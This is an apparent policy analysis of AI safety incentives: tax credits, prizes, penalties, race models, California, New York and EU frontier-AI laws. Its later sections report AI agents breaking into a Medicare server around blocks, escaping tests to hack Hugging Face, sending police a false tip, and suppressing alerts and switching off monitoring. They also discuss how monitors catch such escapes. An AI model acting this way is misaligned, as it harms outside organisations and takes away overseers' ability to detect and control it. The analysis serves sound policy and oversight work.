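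The memo does not specify whether the 25% applies to all of the company's qualifying spending or only to the increase. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel applies it to all qualifying spending. In the example, a hypothetical company spends $40 million and the formula gives $10 million. But Haykel then treats the $10 million as income on which the company doesn't owe tax. That makes it a deduction, which is worth much less than a credit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, it would save the company $2.1 million.

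If a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million, the cost to the government depends heavily on the tax credit's formula and on how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

| Formula | Payment to the company | Cost per additional dollar if the whole rise is additional | Cost per additional dollar if spending would have reached $115 million anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
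| 25% credit on all spending | $30 million | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| Tax exemption equal to 25% of spending | $6.3 million | $0.32 | $1.26 |
| 25% credit on the increase | $5 million | $0.25 | $1.00 |

If a 25% credit covers all safety spending, a company that raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million receives $30 million for at most $20 million of extra work. The government would do better to buy the research itself. The company would get nothing if it spent $100 million again but $25 million if it spent a dollar more, so it could recover a quarter of its safety budget every year by growing that budget very slightly. Haykel writes that the credit rewards new spending instead of existing spending because companies must exceed the previous year's total, but this is true only if the credit covers just the increase.

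A credit on only the increase in safety spending wastes much less money, but it is a weak incentive. If a monitoring team costs $5 million and saves the company only $2 million in expected damage, a 25% credit lowers the team's cost to $3.75 million, and the company still wouldn't hire it.

A team preparing for a release might not qualify for the credit. ARI's list covers eight areas of research, including alignment, data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration, but much of the team's work is operational, such as watching for misuse or keeping engineers on call, and produces no findings to publish. The credit also doesn't depend on when the company does the work, so a company that releases a dangerous model in March could do all of its extra safety research in November and receive the same amount.

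### Why a rolling baseline discourages a surge

ARI's baseline rises whenever a company spends more, which makes a temporary increase expensive. Suppose the same company plans to increase its safety spending by $20 million every year and considers adding another $40 million in the first year to prepare for an especially risky release.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without the surge | $120m | $140m | $160m | $420m |
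| Spending with the surge | $160m | $140m | $160m | $460m |
| Credit on all spending, no surge | $30m | $35m | $40m | $105m |
| Credit on all spending, with surge | $40m | $0 | $40m | $80m |
| Credit on the increase, no surge | $5m | $5m | $5m | $15m |
| Credit on the increase, with surge | $15m | $0 | $5m | $20m |

With a credit on all spending, the surge raises the first year's credit by $10 million but disqualifies the company in the second year. Overall, the company loses $25 million in credits, on top of the $40 million it spent on the surge. A credit on the increase does reward the surge, but with only $5 million, half of what the advertised rate implies. If the company had already planned to increase spending by $40 million or more a year, the surge would only bring the payment forward, because the second year's credit would fall by as much as the first year's rose.

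Congress made the same mistake with the research credit it created in 1981, which also had a rate of 25% and used a company's average research spending over the previous three years as its baseline. An extra dollar of research raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, so a growing company eventually lost nearly all of what it had gained. *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* cites an estimate by the economist Altshuler that the average effective credit rate for an extra dollar of research in 1981 was 1.3%.

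*Tax Policy and Administration*, an assessment by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the research tax credit produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of additional research between 1981 and 1985 and cost $7 billion in tax revenue. The government therefore gave up $2.80 to $7 in revenue for each additional dollar of research. GAO noted that the research might still be worth more to society than it cost, and recommended a fixed baseline for the credit.

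Today's research credit has a milder form of the same fault. Most large companies can claim 14% of their research spending above half of their average for the past three years. Each extra dollar raises that threshold by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, which cancels half of the credit on that dollar. Because the reductions come in later years, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) puts the effective rate at about 8%. It concludes that the complicated baseline targets additional research no better than a flat credit would.

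Newer evidence on how companies respond is more favourable. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit raises research spending by between 8.6% and 34.3%. For each additional dollar of research spending, a flat credit of 8.2% would cost the government about $1.04 at the low estimate and $0.32 at the high one. A safety credit could do as well if companies can expand safety research as easily as other research, but that may be harder because few people have the right training.

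A credit meant for a high-risk window should fix the baseline before the window opens and hold it until the window closes. Over ten years, a fixed baseline would soon be out of date and a fast-growing AI company would collect money for growth it had planned anyway, but this is much less of a problem over six months.

### Credits for buyers and penalties for failure

The law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose a broader set of tax measures. Their 2025 draft, which TaxProf Blog summarises in *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), combined credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products with rising tax penalties for developers that fail to meet safety standards. The penalty revenue would fund public safety research. *Racing to Safety*, the version published in 2026, explains that they chose the tax system because a tax credit can make safety research profitable without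 making research on more powerful models unprofitable.

The tax credit for buyers would work like a rebate on an efficient refrigerator. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a business choosing between two AI providers, where buying from the one with a safety certificate earns a 10% tax credit. Foreign developers would also need the certificate for their American customers to get the credit. Developers would decide how to meet the standard, and would benefit from the credit only when someone buys their product.

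Deciding what to certify is difficult. Arbel's examples include resistance to manipulation, safeguards against misuse and no hidden tendency to deceive, but testers cannot yet measure all of these reliably. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them every six or twelve months. Six months is about as long as the adaptation buffer for hacking abilities, so a certificate could easily be based on the previous year's dangers. A buyer's credit also gives a developer no particular reason to have extra staff ready in the week of a release, unless the certificate requires it.

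The penalties are closer to a readiness payment with a clawback. The tax scholar Narotzki, reviewing the draft, describes surcharges for deploying systems that cause foreseeable harm, and the return of earlier tax benefits after a significant safety failure. A company with more to lose from a bad release has more reason to prepare for it. But if the company has received $30 million in credits and sees a 5% chance of a failure that would forfeit them, the expected clawback is only $1.5 million. Companies also have a reason to hide failures if the clawback depends on disclosure. Narotzki adds that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge AI safety claims, and that companies could move abroad to avoid the penalties.

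Arbel's essay also suggests rewards outside the tax system. Developers that show leadership in safety could get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. Purchasing is the easiest of these to tie to a date, since buyers routinely set delivery dates. Arbel does not suggest it, but a government contract could require the developer to have a tested response team in place 30 days before a release, with no payment until an inspector had confirmed it.

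### Fixed payments for safety milestones

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes a prize scheme for the European Union. It argues that current AI systems need technical breakthroughs to become safe and that the EU mostly relies on bans and penalties. The EU would define a series of safety milestones and announce a fixed reward for each. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive the money, and the others could compete for the next one.

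A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so each milestone would also require good general performance. Testers would try to make the model misbehave, and the public would compare its ordinary answers with those of rival models in blind trials. Using several independent groups of testers should make it harder for a developer to train its model to pass one particular test. Developers would probably still game the tests to some extent, because millions of euros would depend on the scores.

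The EU would also have to choose the size of each reward without knowing what the work would cost. Developers would exaggerate the cost if the EU simply asked them. The proposed solution is to ask each developer what minimum reward would persuade it to compete and what it would pay for an advanced AI chip. The EU would then offer the developer chips at the price stated by another developer that asked for a similar reward.

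Suppose a developer needs €20 million and would pay €30,000 per chip. If it answers honestly, the EU will probably match it with a developer that has similar plans and would pay about the same per chip. If it claims to need €60 million, its match may be a developer with a much bigger project that would pay €45,000 per chip. Ideally the rules would require it to buy at that price, so exaggerating would cost it money.

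This is clever, but it depends on a fairly large group of developers whose demand for chips rises with the cost of their safety plans. With only a handful of frontier developers, a good match may not exist. The developers could also agree on their answers in advance, as the brief acknowledges. The brief recommends erring on the high side, which is sensible if the breakthrough is valuable, but it makes a windfall more likely.

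Under the prize scheme, the government pays nothing if nobody succeeds, so it is much less likely to pay for relabelled work than it would be with a tax credit. It could still pay for a breakthrough that was about to happen anyway. The scheme also has no deadline, so a breakthrough that arrives three months after an open-weight model spreads would earn the full reward. A payer could add one, for example by offering €50 million for success by June and €5 million less for each month after that. But a larger prize can't guarantee that anyone will solve a hard research problem by June. A deadline suits work that engineers already know how to do, such as setting up a response team, but an ordinary contract would probably be better than a prize for that work.

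Paying only the winner is also a poor way to prepare a whole industry. If five companies are about to release models with the same dangerous ability, all five need the safeguard, but four of them would get no prize for installing it. The brief suggests that the EU could require developers to publish their models, which would let rivals copy the method. Publishing the models would also give everyone access to a capable model, so for dangerous abilities it would be better to publish only the safety technique. The vaccine scheme that Rehse and Valet cite as a precedent guaranteed a price for each purchase of a working vaccine, so more than one manufacturer could earn money.

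### Relabelled spending, rich companies and late payment

A safety credit gives a company a reason to classify as much of its work as possible as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also a better product. A company could plausibly count such work as alignment or human-AI collaboration under ARI's categories. The ordinary research credit had the same problem with defining which work qualified. GAO reported in 1989 that the tax authorities had questioned the claims of 79% of the corporations they audited, and that many tax agents found the definition of qualifying research unclear.

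Under a credit on all safety spending, a company could relabel $40 million of its existing projects as safety work and claim $10 million without changing what it does. Because many of these projects do have some effect on safety, an auditor would struggle to prove the claim false. Arbel replies that AI companies already have every incentive to spend on more powerful models, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputation by diverting a modest safety subsidy. But a company that relabels projects doesn't need to divert anything. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose attestations and audits, which would help most if the credit covered a narrow list of activities.

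Public money for rich companies is a separate objection. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) found that 549 corporations with receipts of at least $1 billion had claimed more than half of the $6 billion research credit in 2005. Arbel's answer here is better. The credit for research on rare diseases, introduced in 1983, went to pharmaceutical companies that could already afford the research but preferred to spend on other drugs. Hundreds of new treatments followed. (The same law also gave companies a period of exclusive sales, so the credit does not deserve all of the praise.)

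OpenAI is an example of the same problem with priorities. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%. A subsidy can correct such a choice if it is large enough to sway whoever allocates the computing power. But it would have to compete with subsidies for the company's other work. The 2025 budget law restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, including research on more powerful models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy*. OpenAI has also asked for easier access to the ordinary research credit for rented computing, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports. If OpenAI succeeds, a safety credit will give safety work less of an advantage over other research.

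A tax credit also pays late. A company that prepares for a release in March 2027 would normally claim the credit on a return filed in 2028. If it has no taxable profit, the wait may be far longer. Companies can carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years, so a safety credit under the same rules could pay out long after the model was retired. Haykel suggests that Congress could let loss-making developers receive the credit in cash or sell it. That would shorten the wait, but a small company would still have to hire staff before the money arrived. A large developer can borrow against a credit it is sure to receive, so late payment matters less for it than the lack of a deadline.

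### Rewards where mandates lack support

The main argument for these schemes is that lawmakers might pass them. When ARI launched its proposal, Axios reported that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules and would probably find financial incentives easier to accept. A year later, Arbel argued that a senator can present a tax credit as an investment in American leadership, without voting to restrict American companies while they compete with China. The credit would also pay for research into what counts as good safety practice, which legislators need to know before they can require it. Courts could later treat the practices companies adopted as evidence of reasonable care.

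Arbel also expects rewards to change how companies behave when nobody is monitoring them. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety and a public ranking of developers, and cites a federal workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But safer workplaces are more likely to join such a programme, so the comparison does not show how much membership reduced injuries. A medal would cost little, though, and AI companies compete for researchers who care about their employer's reputation.

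So far, Congress has not found rewards noticeably easier to pass than rules. The 2025 budget law did not include ARI's credit, and no bill to create an AI safety tax credit seems to have followed. The bill closest in form would create a credit for training employees to use, manage and build AI. The credit would cover 30% of training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. Two representatives, one from each party, introduced the bill in February 2026, and BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) lists no progress beyond committee.

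Other bills would pay for research directly. One, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, would fund work on safer models. A Senate bill revived in the same month as the training credit would create prize competitions for researchers, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The research could produce useful methods, but neither bill would pay a developer to be prepared for a particular release.

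Meanwhile, mandates gained support. A House draft from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By September, senators from both parties were negotiating a requirement that developers take reasonable precautions, which government auditors could check by testing the companies' products. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, lists John Thune, the Republican majority leader, among those involved. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within days.

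Arbel's April assessment was therefore too pessimistic about mandates, though it had some basis. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. Later that month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do. A credit might still be the only federal measure that could pass in a given year. But if mandates have a realistic chance, companies offered an early credit may come to expect payment for precautions that a later law would require anyway, a drawback that Arbel's essay mostly overlooks.

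### A race between safe and unsafe companies

Political convenience is a weak reason to choose rewards if they work badly. Mathematical models can help show when companies respond better to rewards and when they respond better to penalties. The three main models below have no deadline, so they can't directly test a payment for a high-risk window.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two AI companies. A safe company pays for precautions and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe company skips them and advances at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a prize so large that other income hardly matters, and companies that finish together share it. An unsafe winner has probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything. Companies gradually copy whichever strategy earns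 more.

If both companies are unsafe, they finish *s* times as fast as two safe companies but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. When *s* is 1.5, this threshold is about 0.33.

An individual company faces a different choice, because it can take the whole prize by being unsafe when its rival is safe. Suppose it is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it earns half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe and avoids disaster, it earns the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, *s* times as fast. Being safe is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, the companies would be better off if both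 were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

These probabilities are high because a disaster in the model hurts only the company that caused it. If a disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize, the lower limit would fall to about 0.03, and safe development would be better for society whenever *p* was above that. Companies would still ignore precautions up to 0.78, because they would not bear the extra harm. Some intervention would therefore be justified over a much wider range than Han and colleagues calculate.

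They then let safe companies punish unsafe rivals or reward other safe companies. A company can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the company itself. Punishment works across the whole conflict zone if it is strong enough to stop the race. Weaker punishment can also help if it slows the rival much more than the punisher. A reward speeds up another safe company, for example through shared staff or knowledge, and helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses.

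Sanctions usually reduce unsafe behaviour by at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better when they slow the giver considerably and speed up the recipient by much more. In one example, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, which lowers the probability above which a rewarding company has the advantage from 0.78 to 0.44. But two companies that reward each other would then both move at speed 2.5, so the rewards succeed by making safe companies faster than unsafe ones, which move at 1.5. A safe company also does best by accepting rewards without giving any, so few companies in the model keep giving them.

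Han and colleagues favour sanctions when the risk of disaster is clearly high. When the risk is unknown, they favour rewards, because strong sanctions can suppress fast development even when the probability of disaster is below 0.33, a range in which their model treats fast development as beneficial. The case for rewards under uncertainty is much weaker if a disaster could harm outsiders, since even a low probability of disaster may then justify precautions.

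The rewards also come from rivals, in the form of speed, whereas a tax credit is money from a government. A government could get closer to the model by offering safe developers computing time or the faster security clearances that Arbel suggests. quevivasbien's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models outside subsidies and finds that helping the more cautious company is usually better when its rival thinks disaster is almost impossible. If the rival is only moderately less cautious, helping the rival can sometimes be better.

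### Minimum standards, subsidies and fines

Many companies build products on someone else's model, so a payer or regulator must decide whose work to influence. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a downstream firm that adapts its model. The two agree on how to divide the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and the downstream firm invests further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

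The table applies the model's formulas to a simple case in which the two companies have the same costs and share revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum standard | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45, for the downstream firm only | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the downstream firm | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

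Without a standard, each company contributes 0.25. Setting a standard of 0.45 for the downstream firm makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer can stop investing in safety because the downstream firm must then do all the work to reach 0.45. The developer saves money, and the downstream firm loses most of its profit. In this case, any standard between about 0.38 and 0.50 has the same effect.

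Stronger standards for both companies double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company wanted the other to invest more but could not rely on a promise to do so, and the standards make that promise credible. This is a good argument for including developers in any permanent standard and against relying on weak rules for the businesses that use their models.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing downstream firms, mainly because it assumes that downstream firms respond differently. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a downstream firm without a binding standard adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the developer provides, so a cut by the developer makes the product less safe. A weak standard forces the downstream firm to make up for the cut, which protects the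 developer's revenue. Tsoy's downstream firms bring safety up to the same total even without a standard, however much the developer cuts, because each extra unit of safety work costs them the same and they bear the cost of accidents. A standard below that total changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety.

In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the parties agree on how to divide revenue before anyone invests, whereas Tsoy's developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Customers will therefore pay Tsoy's developer less for a model that leaves them with more safety work. The developer may still invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit it creates.

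Tsoy also compares three ways to increase safety. Audits that enforce a minimum standard and fines for accidents both raise investment in safety without using much public money, but they reduce companies' profits, and very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits at the government's expense, though it could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

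A subsidy can still fail if it goes to the wrong company. Suppose the downstream firms want a total of 100 units of safety, and the developer provides 40 and they provide 60. If a subsidy persuades the developer to provide 60, the downstream firms cut their own work to 40, and the total stays at 100. Paying the downstream firms would raise the total, because it depends on how much safety they want. Paying the developer raises the total once the developer alone provides enough that the downstream firms have stopped investing. A tax credit only for frontier developers could therefore move safety work from one company to another without adding any, even if every dollar of the developer's claim were for new work.

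This warning applies best to ordinary faults, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies add safety training, that enforcement is perfect, and that cost changes are too small for any downstream firm to drive out its competitors. A downstream firm can give a chatbot more training on booking rules, but it can't prevent a criminal from using the same developer's model to attack a hospital. The developer's own safeguards matter most against that danger, and neither a customer's complaints nor its negotiating power gives the developer enough reason to pay for them.

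## Permanent safety duties for AI developers

A government can require developers to protect people other than their customers, even if the customers wouldn't pay for that protection. California and the European Union already have laws covering the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws set part of the baseline for any readiness payment, because a company paid for work it must do anyway receives a windfall. Payments could still fund plenty of extra work, since the American laws mostly require a developer to write its own safety plan and follow it.

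### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

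Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, limits the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

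The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's RAISE Act nearly the same text. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme. Large developers fund the office, which can write further rules on what they must report or publish.

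The EU's AI Act covers more models. As passed in 2024, it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, could cause large-scale harm. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists weapons, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control among these risks. A code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

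| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments by release day | Same | Test the model and reduce serious risks |
| After release | Follow the company's own plan for handling incidents | Same | Keep assessing and reducing risks |
| Staff and resources | No minimum | No minimum | "Appropriate" resources, under the code |
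| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

None of the three specifies how many monitors a company must have or how many hours they must work. The EU code comes closest, because signatories promise to give the people responsible for safety enough staff, money and computing power. A regulator could argue that "enough" means more in the weeks around a risky release, but the company first decides for itself how much is enough.

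### Following a plan the company wrote

The Texas winter-proofing rule requires a power plant to keep running in the cold, and an inspector can check the pipes. SB 53 requires an AI company to follow its own safety framework but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. If a framework promises that staff will watch every internal AI agent around the clock, the company breaks the law when a shift goes unfilled. A rival that promises only to review a sample of records "periodically" can do far less and still comply. A company may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and researchers and journalists can compare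 companies' public frameworks. Both should discourage the emptiest promises.

The EU's duty to reduce risks comes closer to setting a required level of safety. Signatories to the code still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must not go ahead with a model whose risk exceeds that limit.

American legislators considered stricter rules. SB 53 leaves out requirements from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Late changes to SB 53 also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped audits and lowered its fines.

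A fine of $1 million is small compared with the cost of safety work. The company from the start of this discussion would spend $5 million on a monitoring team that saves it only $2 million in expected damage. If it promised the team in its framework and never hired it, breaking the promise would leave it $2 million better off even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation would make the two choices cost the same. Under the EU's limit, a company with $10 billion in sales could be fined $300 million, so hiring the team would be worthwhile if the chance of the full fine were more than 1%.

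### What companies promise without a law

Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and have since changed them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards could not keep up with a model's dangers. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

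Anthropic's argument fairly describes a race in which no developer can count on a rival to wait. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The argument is therefore a good reason for a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) calls for something close to one, a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace.

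Anthropic has still paused some of its work voluntarily since dropping the commitment. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and over the summer it paused outside cyber tests and the riskier kinds of training. These pauses were real sacrifices, though much smaller than halting work on a new model, and outsiders could not have relied on them in advance.

The federal government has also relied on promises. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that in September, President Trump gathered technology leaders to sign an agreement to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". A company that breaks such a promise may lose some trust, but no inspector checks whether it complies.

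### Two incidents far from any launch

Payments for high-risk windows are based on the assumption that danger comes at roughly predictable times. But in 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) caused trouble outside those windows, during tests and other internal work.

One of them broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that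 the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team searched billions of past runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later and attributed the delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

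The second incident did less harm. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a form claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police later found the message in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October.

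Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. A payment for extra monitoring from 30 days before the release to 30 days after would have ended eight months before the false tip. The Medicare agent was an internal model, so a payer could not have used a public calendar to decide when to start.

Other failures disclosed in 2026 also took a long time to find. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic disclosed that it had found cases of three Claude models getting into the systems of three organisations, the earliest from April.

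In one case, Anthropic was much slower to detect unauthorized access to its models than to stop it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without filters for dangerous biology. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. An on-call team would have added little to that response, but better monitoring might have closed the route weeks earlier.

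California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. If he is right, the attack had a predictable window of risk, which opened when the test began. But only the developer knew that date, so such a window suits a legal duty better than an outside payment. Nobody would have identified the Medicare and Philadelphia cases as risky in advance, since one agent was looking up statistics and the other was practising on web pages.

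### Whether the laws reach these incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly as four kinds of event. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. The second and third, theft of a model and loss of control over it, count only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

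The Medicare breach probably fits none of these. It injured nobody, and published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The false tip fits even less well. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may fall below the computing threshold. New York uses the same definitions.

Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to notify California, not Australia. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August in California and 15 August in New York, while the actual notice came on 10 September. These deadlines would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because they are counted from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, and a company that rarely checks its records has less to report.

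California has turned to older laws instead. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the start of October for information about cyber incidents. On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

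A broad duty not to endanger the public can cover accidents that legislators did not list, and the profits at stake may be much larger than $1 million. But a court will decide the case long after the attack, and until then other developers can only guess which precautions the court will expect.

Some lawyers say the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A European Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during tests, but would do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Under that approach, the Commission would act only after a company's containment had failed, whereas ERCOT inspects Texas power plants before cold weather arrives.

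Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The law would then cover testing, and a decision on whether it does could affect readiness more than the size of any fine.

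### What continuous monitoring might have changed

Until the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of records afterwards. It has since added a separate AI system that looks for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. When this system flags an action, it stops the action from taking effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

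A similar monitor would probably have stopped the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent repeatedly got around blocks, so the monitor would have had several chances to intervene. Even a monitor that only raised an alarm could have cut the time to discovery from weeks to hours.

The Philadelphia case is less clear because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might have allowed the tip. To block it, the monitor would have needed a broader rule, such as one against giving false information to real people.

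ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new detection tools blocked all the cases it had disclosed, including the false tip, when it tested them. This result is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next failure may look different. As a cruder but safer precaution, the company has restricted live internet access in its internal tests until it can show that the tools are reliable.

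Monitoring at this scale also needs human reviewers. If a company runs a billion tasks and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff have 100,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. Tired or hurried reviewers may overlook real problems. Anthropic found that its own staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

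Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An inspector would therefore need to test a company's monitor against an agent trying to defeat it, not just confirm that the monitor exists.

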